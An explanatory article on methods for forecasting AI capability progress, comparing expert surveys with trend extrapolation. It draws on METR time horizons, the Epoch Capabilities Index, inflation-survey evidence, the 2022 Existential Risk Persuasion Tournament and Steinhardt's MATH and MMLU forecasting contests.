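# Expert forecasts and trend extrapolation as ways to predict AI progress

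## Two ways to forecast AI progress, and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting AI progress means predicting how capable AI systems will be on some date, or when they will reach some level of capability. People do this in two main ways. Expert elicitation means collecting forecasts from selected people in a structured form, usually as probabilities, medians and intervals. Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past results and extending it to predict future values. Forecasters often apply both methods to the same quantity, and the answers often differ.

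Several forecasting records from AI, and a much longer one from economics, bear on three questions: when surveyed experts forecast better than a trend model, how to tell that a model has become less accurate on results that came out after it was fitted, and how experts' forecasts come to depend on the models they are supposed to check. A careless choice about seemingly minor details of scoring can change the answer to any of them.

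### Asking people

In an invented example, the best AI system's score on a fixed 500-question benchmark was 10% in January 2024, 20% in January 2025 and 36% in January 2026. In January 2026, an organiser asks five specialists to forecast the best score in January 2027. Each gives a median (a value she thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below) and an 80% interval (a range she thinks has an 80% chance of containing the outcome). Their medians are 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 75%. The organiser combines them by taking the middle one, 50%. The mean would be 53%, because the 75% forecast raises it. Using the middle forecast limits the effect of a wild guess, but it also ignores how high the fifth specialist's forecast is, even if she knows something the others don't.

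Choosing whom to ask is harder. AI researchers know the technology, while superforecasters, people selected for their top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, know how to put numbers on uncertain events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) see no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise above the other. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that they discuss, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two milestones sound nearly alike.

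Experts can take account of developments that don't yet show in the data, such as a new training method or a chip shortage, while an extrapolated curve can't. Combining their forecasts helps to the extent that their errors differ. If a panel of five specialists all took their numbers from the same chart, their combined forecast adds little to it.

### Fitting a curve

An extrapolator has to choose a measure, a curve and a fitting window (the stretch of past data that the curve has to match). For the invented benchmark, a straight line through the three raw percentages gives 48% for January 2027. A curve of constant percentage growth gives about 70%, and then 132% a year later, which is impossible. Without the 2024 score, a straight line gives 52%. So three data points support forecasts from 48% to 70%, even if the benchmark measures something interesting.

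Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks they can't yet do. When every system scores near zero on a task, extending the trend in a straight line may put success decades or centuries away, but past benchmark scores have not moved in straight lines. For such tasks, he prefers reasoning from first principles, for example from the computing power of the human brain, to using a survey. He also gives an example that combines expert judgment with extrapolation. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, then extended their answer forward and estimated that the rest would take a century or more.

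### Three curves

The natural scale for a benchmark score is log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the score as a fraction. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and 4% means odds of 1 to 24, so the odds have roughly doubled. A rise from 10% (1 to 9) to 19% (about 1 to 4.3) also roughly doubles them. In natural logarithms:

- from 2% to 4%, log-odds rise from −3.89 to −3.18, a gain of 0.71;
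- from 10% to 19%, they rise from −2.20 to −1.45, a gain of 0.75.

The second rise is four and a half times the first in percentage points, but the two are about equal in log-odds. A straight line in log-odds never passes 0% or 100%. In ordinary percentages, it becomes a curve that rises slowly at first, speeds up through the middle and flattens near the top. The invented scores lie exactly on such a line because their odds multiply by 2.25 each year, and extending the line gives 56% for January 2027.

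For a quantity with no obvious ceiling, such as the length of task a system can handle, forecasters mostly use an exponential:

$$y(t) = y_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Here $y_0$ is the starting value and $d$ is the doubling time. Small differences in $d$ compound. A quantity that starts at one hour grows to 16 hours in 28 months if the doubling time is seven months, and to 128 hours if it is four.

An S-curve also begins almost exponentially but levels off at a ceiling. For a benchmark, the ceiling is close to 100%. For task length, nobody knows where the ceiling is or whether there is one, so the modeller has to estimate it along with the curve's other parameters. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. For example, suppose three curves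 start at 1 and at first roughly double with each step. After three steps, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 is at 7.5, one with a ceiling of 1,000 is at 7.9, and a pure exponential is at 8, which is too close for any realistic measurement to tell them apart. After ten steps, they are at 91, 506 and 1,024.

### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, created the time horizon, which expresses an AI system's ability as a length of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, lasting from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, estimated the rest, and ran AI systems on the same tasks. For each system they fitted a success curve, $p = \sigma(\beta(\log h - \log t))$, where $t$ is the human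 time for a task, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. The 50% time horizon is $h$, because when $t = h$ the term in brackets is zero and $p$ is 50%. If $h$ is one hour and $\beta$ is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, the curve gives 35% success on a two-hour task, 65% on a half-hour task and 80% on a 12-minute task, so the 80% time horizon is 12 minutes. These times are how long the tasks take humans, and the system itself usually works for much less time. The horizon also depends on the type of task. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

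Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Any single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early systems all score near 0% and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, address this by giving each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$, so that the expected score is $\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$. They estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. With steepness 1 and two benchmarks of difficulty 0 and 3, a model of capability 1 should score 73% and 12%, and a model of capability 3 should score 95% and 50%. Models tested on both benchmarks make it possible to put the two on a common scale, so a model tested on only one can still be compared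 with the rest. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch rescales them for the published index. A single number hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than expected on a coding benchmark and lower than expected on one that involves images.

Neither measure uses release dates in its calculation. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that the exponential growth in METR's plot is therefore a finding rather than an assumption of the formula. The two measures also agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found a nearly straight-line relation between their capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon ($R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), so steady growth in the ECI corresponds roughly to exponential growth in the time horizon.

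### Scoring a forecast

A forecast's origin is the date on which someone made it, and the forecast can use no information from after that date. In-sample fit is how closely a curve matches the data used to build it. Out-of-sample error is how far the curve's predictions are from data not used to build it, which here means results that arrived after the origin. Good in-sample fit is easy to achieve. The log-odds line and a parabola both pass exactly through all three invented scores. Their forecasts for 2027 are close, with the line giving 56% and the parabola 58%, but for 2029 the line gives 87% and the parabola 120%.

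Statisticians sometimes hold back part of their existing data and score a model on that part. Nguyen and Fithian do this with METR's results, and a curve with a bend scores better than METR's straight line. This method is a good test of how to measure a time horizon, but it can't show whether the trend in time horizons will continue, because all the data come from the past.

The simplest score is absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. If the invented benchmark is at 60% in January 2027, the panel's forecast of 50% has an absolute error of 10 percentage points.

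Absolute error is misleading for quantities that grow by doubling. A forecast of 4 hours is off by 12 if the outcome is 16 hours, and so is a forecast of 100 hours if the outcome is 112, but only the first is a serious failure. The error in doublings is $\log_2(\text{outcome}/\text{forecast})$, which is 2 for the first forecast and 0.16 for the second. A negative value means the forecast was too high. Multiplying this error by the doubling time converts it to calendar time, so if the quantity doubles every four months, the first forecast was eight months behind.

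This score has two weaknesses when the outcome is a time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems, so a doubling in that range means less progress than a doubling elsewhere. The outcome is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the model Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, about three and a half doublings, so a miss of half a doubling on one model is weak evidence against the forecaster.

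The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A specialist who gives 70% to "the best score will be at least 50%" gets $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if it happens and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the specialist believes 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. Some studies add up the squared differences for both yes and no, which doubles all these scores.

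Interval coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the outcome. If someone gives 80% intervals on ten questions, about eight should contain the outcome. Six suggests overconfidence, but only weakly, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get six or fewer about 12% of the time if the questions were unrelated. The chance is higher when the questions are related, as AI questions usually are, because one surprising model can push a dozen benchmark scores out of their intervals in the same week. Coverage also needs to be reported with a measure of interval width, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the score but is useless as a forecast.

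### Baselines and a fair comparison

An absolute error of 10 points could be very good or very bad, depending on how hard the question was, and simple baselines give a rough idea of that difficulty. The no-change rule repeats the latest value. A simple trend rule continues the recent rate of change, for instance by adding last year's gain again. Both rules use only past results, so a forecaster who can't beat them has added no useful information to those results. Here is how the January 2026 forecasts for the invented benchmark would do under two possible outcomes.

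| Forecast for January 2027 | Value | Error if the outcome is 60% | Error if the outcome is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel median | 50% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Straight line in log-odds | 56% | 4 points | 11 points |
| No change | 36% | 24 points | 9 points |
| Last year's gain again | 52% | 8 points | 7 points |

At 60% the panel easily beats the no-change rule but loses to the crude trend rule. When scores are rising fast, anyone who expects a rise will look skilful compared with the no-change rule, so the comparison also needs the trend rule. At 45% the log-odds line does worse than the no-change rule. The order of the forecasters reverses between the two columns, so a single question can't show which method is better.

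The comparison also has to use the same data cutoff for both methods. If the trend is fitted to data through January and the survey closes in June, the experts have seen five more months of results. If the measure doubles every four months, that gap covers one and a quarter doublings, which could easily make the experts' judgement look better than it is.

Both methods also need the same data vintage, meaning the version of the series that existed on a given date. METR has changed its series several times. It enlarged the task suite after the original paper, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update for METR that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with tasks far longer and more open-ended than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's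 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A modeller who reruns an old forecast on the corrected series uses figures that no expert could have seen at the time.

Hindsight can also affect how a test is designed. Ho and colleagues tested their extrapolation by forecasting from September 2024, using only models released before then. They chose that month because they knew that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had arrived just afterwards. This made the test deliberately hard, and they are open about it. A modeller who wanted a flattering result could use the same knowledge to choose a favourable date or curve. Forecasts from a survey that closed in September 2024 can't be adjusted in this way, because they were recorded by then.

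## US inflation: where surveys have beaten statistical models

Economists have compared surveys with statistical models of US inflation for decades, a far longer record than any in AI. Since the mid-1980s the surveys have usually been more accurate, but they have also failed badly, most recently in 2021.

*Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?* (Ang, Bekaert and Wei, 2006) compared three surveys with 30 models. The Livingston survey polls economists from industry, government and universities twice a year. The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) polls a panel drawn mostly from business every quarter. The Michigan survey polls ordinary households every month on how much they expect prices to rise. Each survey's forecast is the median answer.

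Five of the models used only past inflation. Ten were Phillips curves, which predict inflation from its own past and from the state of the economy, such as GDP growth or unemployment. The other fifteen used interest rates, which should reflect what investors expect inflation to be. The benchmark was a simple model of past inflation, known as ARMA(1,1):

$$\pi_{t+1} = \mu + \phi\,\pi_t + \psi\,\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

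Here $\pi_t$ is inflation in quarter $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of it that the model did not predict. The parameters $\mu$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are estimated from past data. The forecast for next quarter depends on the latest inflation figure and the latest forecast error, and repeating the step four times gives a forecast for the year.

Ang and colleagues tested the models out of sample. Starting at the end of 1985, they fitted each model to the data up to that quarter, forecast inflation over the following year, then moved forward one quarter and repeated this until the data ended in 2002. They ran a second test starting at the end of 1995. The conditions favoured the models, because GDP and similar series included later revisions that no forecaster could have seen at the time, and because the models had data up to the end of each quarter, while SPF members had to answer in the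 middle of it.

### The results

The measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. The table shows each method's RMSE divided by the benchmark's, so a number below 1 means the method beat the benchmark. CPI is the consumer price index, core CPI leaves out food and energy, and PCE is a separate price index that the Federal Reserve watches closely.

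| Method | CPI, from 1985 | CPI, from 1995 | Core CPI, from 1985 | PCE, from 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, ARMA(1,1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No change from the past year | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Regime-switching model | 1.25 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Best Phillips curve | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| Best interest-rate model | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| SPF | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
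| Livingston | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| Michigan (households) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.19 | 1.22 |

For CPI inflation from 1985 onward, the Survey of Professional Forecasters had a root mean squared error of 0.89 percentage points, compared with 1.14 for the benchmark. Even households forecast inflation more accurately than the best of ten Phillips curves, although Ang and colleagues gave that curve an advantage by picking it after seeing the results.

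One model did beat all three surveys on the CPI after 1995. It lets inflation switch between two patterns of behaviour, and by then inflation had become much less persistent. But the model's earlier record was poor, so a forecaster in 1995 had no reason to choose it. Ang and colleagues checked which method had the best record so far in each quarter from late 1995 to late 2001. For the CPI and core CPI it was the SPF every time. (They left the Livingston survey out of this check because it runs only twice a year.)

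The surveys, which don't ask about PCE inflation, predicted it less accurately than the no-change rule did, even though they predicted CPI inflation well and the two measures had a correlation of 0.95 from 1986 to 2002. A linear correction based on the SPF's past errors reduced its PCE ratio from 1.20 to 0.98. The same kind of correction raised its CPI ratio from 0.78 to 0.96, so adjusting a panel for its past bias can make its forecasts less accurate.

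Ang and colleagues also estimated how much weight each forecast should get in a combination by regressing actual inflation on the SPF and the best model of each type, updating the weights every quarter. The SPF received about 0.8 of the total weight for the CPI measures. Combining forecasts didn't help much. For the CPI after 1995, a plain average of the best methods had a ratio of 0.99, and weights based on past performance only lowered it to about the SPF's own 0.86. Core CPI was an exception, since some weighted combinations reached 0.65 or 0.66, compared with 0.70 for the SPF.

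This evidence is weaker than it looks because year-ahead forecasts made every quarter cover overlapping periods. The longer test contains only about 17 separate years, and the shorter one about seven. When Ang and colleagues allowed for the overlap and for uncertainty in the models' parameters, the weight on the surveys after 1995 was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Where the advantage comes from

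The surveys forecast the CPI better than combinations of many models and better than a Phillips curve built on an index of 65 economic series, so drawing on more data than any one model probably doesn't fully explain their advantage. All three surveys also beat the no-change rule on the CPI, so their members were not just repeating last year's inflation.

The surveys did better partly because they adjusted faster. Inflation became lower and steadier in the mid-1980s, and models fitted to data going back to the 1950s were slow to reflect this. When Ang and colleagues refitted the models to only the latest ten years of data, the best model of past inflation had a ratio of 0.88 for the CPI after 1995, close to the SPF's 0.86 but still behind Livingston's 0.79. On core CPI, a Phillips curve fitted to ten years of data almost matched Livingston, at 0.560 against 0.557. Both models were again picked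 as the best in hindsight, but much of the surveys' advantage late in the period seems to have come from the models' use of old data.

Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, ran their own contest among a large set of methods and also found that surveys beat models, often by a wide margin. They then tried a very simple rule that takes only two numbers from the survey: its estimate of inflation in the current quarter (a "nowcast") and its long-run forecast. The rule draws a smooth path from one to the other. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation* (2015) calls the distance between current inflation and its expected long-run rate the inflation gap, and a glide path just closes this gap gradually. One way to write it is

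$$f_h = L + \rho^h (N - L)$$

where $f_h$ is the forecast for $h$ quarters ahead, $N$ is the nowcast, $L$ is the long-run forecast and $\rho$ is the share of the gap that remains after each quarter. If inflation is now 4%, the long-run forecast is 2% and half the gap closes each quarter, the forecasts are 3%, 2.5%, 2.25% and 2.1%.

Faust and Wright found this rule competitive with the full survey, and about as good as the models or better. So most of the panel's advantage seems to come from the nowcast and the long-run forecast, and whatever its members know about the quarters in between adds little on average. Both of these inputs are expert judgements, so the rule's accuracy still depends on experts. Experts are likely to do well at the nowcast because they can see petrol prices and news reports weeks before the official index comes out, while a model of past inflation can't be updated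 until then. The long-run forecast moves slowly, but it can reflect changes such as a shift in central bank policy before years of data confirm them.

### The models inside the surveys

Ang and colleagues presume that many of the best analysts in the Livingston survey and the SPF rely on models of past inflation and Phillips curves, the same kinds of models that the surveys beat.

More direct evidence comes from the euro area, where the European Central Bank (ECB) runs its own Survey of Professional Forecasters. In autumn 2008 it asked participants about their methods. Meyler and Rubene, in *Results of a special questionnaire for participants in the ECB Survey*, report that participants widely used structural models, which are built on economic theory, and time-series models. Judgement also played a key role, especially when participants gave probabilities for a range of outcomes. Their assumptions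 differed and came mostly from their own institutions, which should make their errors less alike than if they had all started from one published model.

Goldstein and Gorodnichenko (2019), in *Macroeconomic Persistence and Forward Information*, describe a forecast as a standard prediction plus an adjustment for what the forecaster knows about the future. For example, a forecaster whose model predicts 2.4% inflation might add 0.3 points because the government has announced a sales tax rise. If most SPF members work this way, the inflation record is a comparison of models plus judgement with models alone, and is weak evidence about how well experts would do without models.

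### When the surveys failed

Whether surveys beat models depends on the variable and the period. For inflation, the surveys' good record starts in the 1980s. From 1960 to 1985 the Livingston survey did slightly worse than the benchmark, with a ratio of 1.05 and an RMSE of 2.3 percentage points. From 1986 to 2002 its ratio was 0.79 and its RMSE was 0.9 points. The survey failed to track the rises in inflation of the late 1950s, the late 1960s and both halves of the 1970s, when a good forecast would have been most valuable. Ang and colleagues also cite evidence that surveys of GDP growth show the opposite pattern, beating a simple model before 1985 and doing worse than it afterwards.

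Consumer prices rose 7.0% in 2021. Early that year, the SPF's median forecast was a little over 2%, so the panel missed by almost 5 percentage points, more than five times its RMSE in the 1985–2002 test. The no-change rule, which predicted a repeat of 2020's 1.4% rise, did worse, missing by 5.6 points.

Inflation reached 9.1% in the year to June 2022. In late 2021, when it was already above 5%, the professionals still expected it to be back at around 3% a year later, and it ended 2022 at 6.5%. This time, simply repeating the latest figure would have been closer. The forecasters could read the present well enough, and their long-run view held up reasonably, since inflation was down to 3.4% by the end of 2023. Their mistake was about the path in between: they expected the gap to close much too fast. They had plenty of information from outside the series, including news of government stimulus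 and supply shortages, but most of them underestimated its effects. (Nobody could have been expected to include the energy shock that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.)

### Three conditions to test on AI

The inflation record suggests that a survey should beat an extrapolated trend when its respondents have useful information from outside the data series, judge current conditions more accurately, or notice early that the long-run level has changed. Each of these conditions can be tested on AI forecasts.

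If AI researchers have useful knowledge that isn't in the benchmark data, their forecasts should be more accurate than trend extrapolations with the same data cutoff, and a forecast that combines the two should give the experts substantial weight. The experience of 2021 is a reason to demand this evidence, because forecasters can have relevant information and still misjudge how much it matters.

The advantage experts get from knowing more about the present is easier to isolate. Suppose the longest published time horizon is 10 hours, but experts correctly believe that a model already in use inside a company has a horizon of 20 hours. If horizons double every four months, the experts start four months ahead of the published trend. We can test how much this matters by restarting the trend from the experts' estimate of the present, as Faust and Wright did with inflation, and seeing how much of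 the experts' advantage remains.

The third condition has to be adapted for AI. Inflation tends to return to a long-run level, partly because central banks aim for one. AI capabilities have no such level, and the nearest equivalent is a long-run growth rate. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, a forecast from the old trend will be about 1.3 doublings too low after a year. Experts who notice the change early should beat a curve fitted to the whole record. But they might do so just by looking at the last few points, so a fairer test would also compare them with a curve fitted only to recent data, like the inflation models with ten-year windows. The test also has to count false alarms, when experts announce a change of pace that doesn't happen.

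These tests will be much weaker in AI than in economics. The first models in the 1985 test could already draw on about 135 quarters of CPI data, and SPF forecasters have predicted CPI inflation every quarter since 1981. Details of the index have changed over that time, but it still measures the cost of what consumers buy. METR first published its time horizon in 2025 and has already revised it. Benchmarks reach their ceiling so quickly that a panel rarely gets to answer the same question many times and learn from its errors. Asking about a dozen benchmarks at once doesn't make up for this, since one strong model can raise scores on all of them.

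## The 2022 forecasting tournament: experts against two simple rules

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, some for 2024 and some for as late as 2100. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on one of these subjects or on existential risk in general. The institute later compared the first batch of forecasts with the no-change rule and a simple trend rule.

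Across all the questions scored so far, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters were further off.

### How the tournament worked

Participants first forecast alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups to discuss the questions and forecast again. Later they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the whole process.

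An organiser can pay people for accuracy on a question that resolves in two years, but not on one that resolves in 2100. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the tournament used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other participants will forecast. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate didn't materially change either side's views. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and feedback that often took more than a week to arrive.

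### The AI results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes. Three concern the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

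| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures are presumably the probability that forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the one that occurred. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50%, because outcomes would be above her median as often as below it. If the four questions were unrelated, she would average 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. But the questions are related, because better language models help on all four. If the results were perfectly correlated, they would count as a single result, and the chances would be about 1 in 10 and 1 in 4. Bad luck could therefore explain the experts' 24.6% fairly easily, and the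 superforecasters' 9.7% less easily.

The experts may also have done better on AI partly because they were generally optimistic about technology. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were probably mostly different people, so this doesn't prove that the AI experts were just optimists. But optimistic forecasts did better on all four AI questions, so those questions can't show that the AI experts knew more. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

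### Why the simple rules were hard to beat

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this pooled forecast beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The participants had some skill, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

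The institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, and about quantities that change slowly. The unlikely events give the no-change rule an advantage that has little to do with foresight, because over a few years in which none of them happens, it can beat a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 5% to each of 20 unrelated events, while the rule gives each of them 0%. There is a 36% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the rule beats her with a perfect Brier score of zero. If one event does happen, her squared errors add up to 0.95 and the rule's to 1, so she wins narrowly.

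The institute's summary doesn't separate the AI questions from the others in this comparison. The three language benchmark questions asked about the best score by any system, which can't fall, so a sensible median forecast was at or above the existing record. Both groups gave the outcomes less than a 50% chance, so their medians were below the outcomes but at least as close to them as the old records, which the no-change rule predicted. On the Olympiad question, even a forecast of 2.3% was better than the no-change rule, which expected no gold medal. The rule's good record therefore probably comes from the other questions.

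The trend rule is harder to judge because its forecast for a benchmark can depend heavily on the date it's made, and MATH is an extreme example of this.

### Steinhardt's contest and the jump on MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created MATH, started a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. He used Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities, and offered $5,000 in prizes per question. Forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

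Steinhardt (2022) reports the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. The best score on MATH was 6.9% in August 2021. Forecasters predicted it would reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%, a rise almost four times as large as predicted when measured in log-odds. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the outcome was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on a test of robustness against deliberately misleading images.

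The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and even that was sooner than Steinhardt had expected. He suspects the median machine learning researcher would have done even worse, though he had no recorded forecasts to check this.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but doesn't explain the miss on MATH. The MATH score of 50.3% was even more of an outlier in the forecaster Eli Lifland's own published prediction, and he later estimated a 90% chance that it would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026 using software without such limits. The 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

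Google's Minerva model produced the jump to 50.3%, and Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. If the question had resolved a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%. The forecasters would have been too optimistic by about 6 points, and the no-change rule would have been almost exactly right.

The same jump would have made a trend forecast too high the following year. Adding the past year's gain again would have given about 94% for June 2023, and a straight line in log-odds gives about 93%. The outcome was 69.6%, so the trend was about 24 points too high, while the no-change rule was 19 points too low. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that his own forecast from July 2022 did better than either. The outcome was at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had looked at overall trends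 but also listed specific ways scores might improve, such as larger models and more training on mathematics, and most of them happened. He admits that he forgot an important one, which is that larger models are usually also trained on more data. He also acknowledges that two questions are a small sample.

### What the AI experts knew about the present

Surveys of inflation succeeded in large part because respondents estimated current conditions well, and knowledge of current conditions also mattered for forecasts of MATH scores. In the XPT's first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had already achieved. They had failed to predict Minerva, and Steinhardt thinks the AI experts may have done better simply because they heard of it before making their forecasts. The superforecasters had raised their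 forecasts by the final stage, but they were still too low.

Hypermind's forecasters made a similar mistake on MMLU. In July 2022 their median for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would give 74.2%. Another XPT participant, commenting on *AI forecasting two years in*, says that he skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. He had good reason to skip it, but the panel's forecast therefore lacked his valuable knowledge.

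Steinhardt ranked the forecasts available in 2023. He put himself and the Metaculus crowd, a large group of volunteers on a public forecasting site, about level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The XPT hadn't asked about 2023, so he compared its 2024 forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MMLU the chances were 50% and 30%. All four should have been around 5%. Steinhardt was comparing forecasts with other forecasts, but the two XPT groups ranked in the same order when the institute later scored them against actual outcomes.

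Sarma and colleagues conclude from this record that machine learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The evidence that researchers improved is weak, because Steinhardt was comparing their written, quantitative forecasts from the second year with an impression of the first year that he had formed from informal conversations and his own surprise. He thinks that people who choose to register forecasts may be better at forecasting, and that they try harder when their answer counts.

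### Opposite errors in the Metaculus tournament

Forecasters have not underestimated every measure of AI progress. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023, checking where each outcome fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles.

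Across all 69 questions, he found no evidence of bias, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The overestimates may not mean that AI itself progressed more slowly than people expected. Prieto points out that some of the computing questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most questions also came due before or very soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

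The crowd's accuracy was poor. About 70% of its forecasts beat a flat distribution over the allowed range. Its average log score was 0.70 (higher is better), compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus. Forecasts were no more accurate when the horizon was shorter or when the question attracted more forecasters.

XPT teams defended forecasts of slower AI progress by arguing that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. An analysis from July 2021 had found only weak and inconclusive evidence of such a bias in 64 resolved questions. Even if the bias was real, it was a mistake to correct for it on benchmarks, where the forecasts in Prieto's sample were too low.

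### Which of the forecasters' reasons failed

Hadshar summarises the XPT teams' written arguments about when advanced AI would arrive. Those who expected slow progress argued that scaling laws, the regular relation between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it, might stop holding. They also thought that training data might run short, that the last steps might be the hardest, and that current trends might be unsustainable. One objection to citing recent progress was that it gave too much weight to the recent past.

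Some of these arguments may yet prove right about advanced AI, but they were a poor basis for predicting the next two years. Lack of data didn't stop scores from rising on either MMLU or MATH. Steinhardt attributes the MMLU gains up to June 2023 mainly to scaling up. He attributes the MATH gains to GPT-4, which was probably both larger and better trained than its predecessors, and to training on step-by-step solutions.

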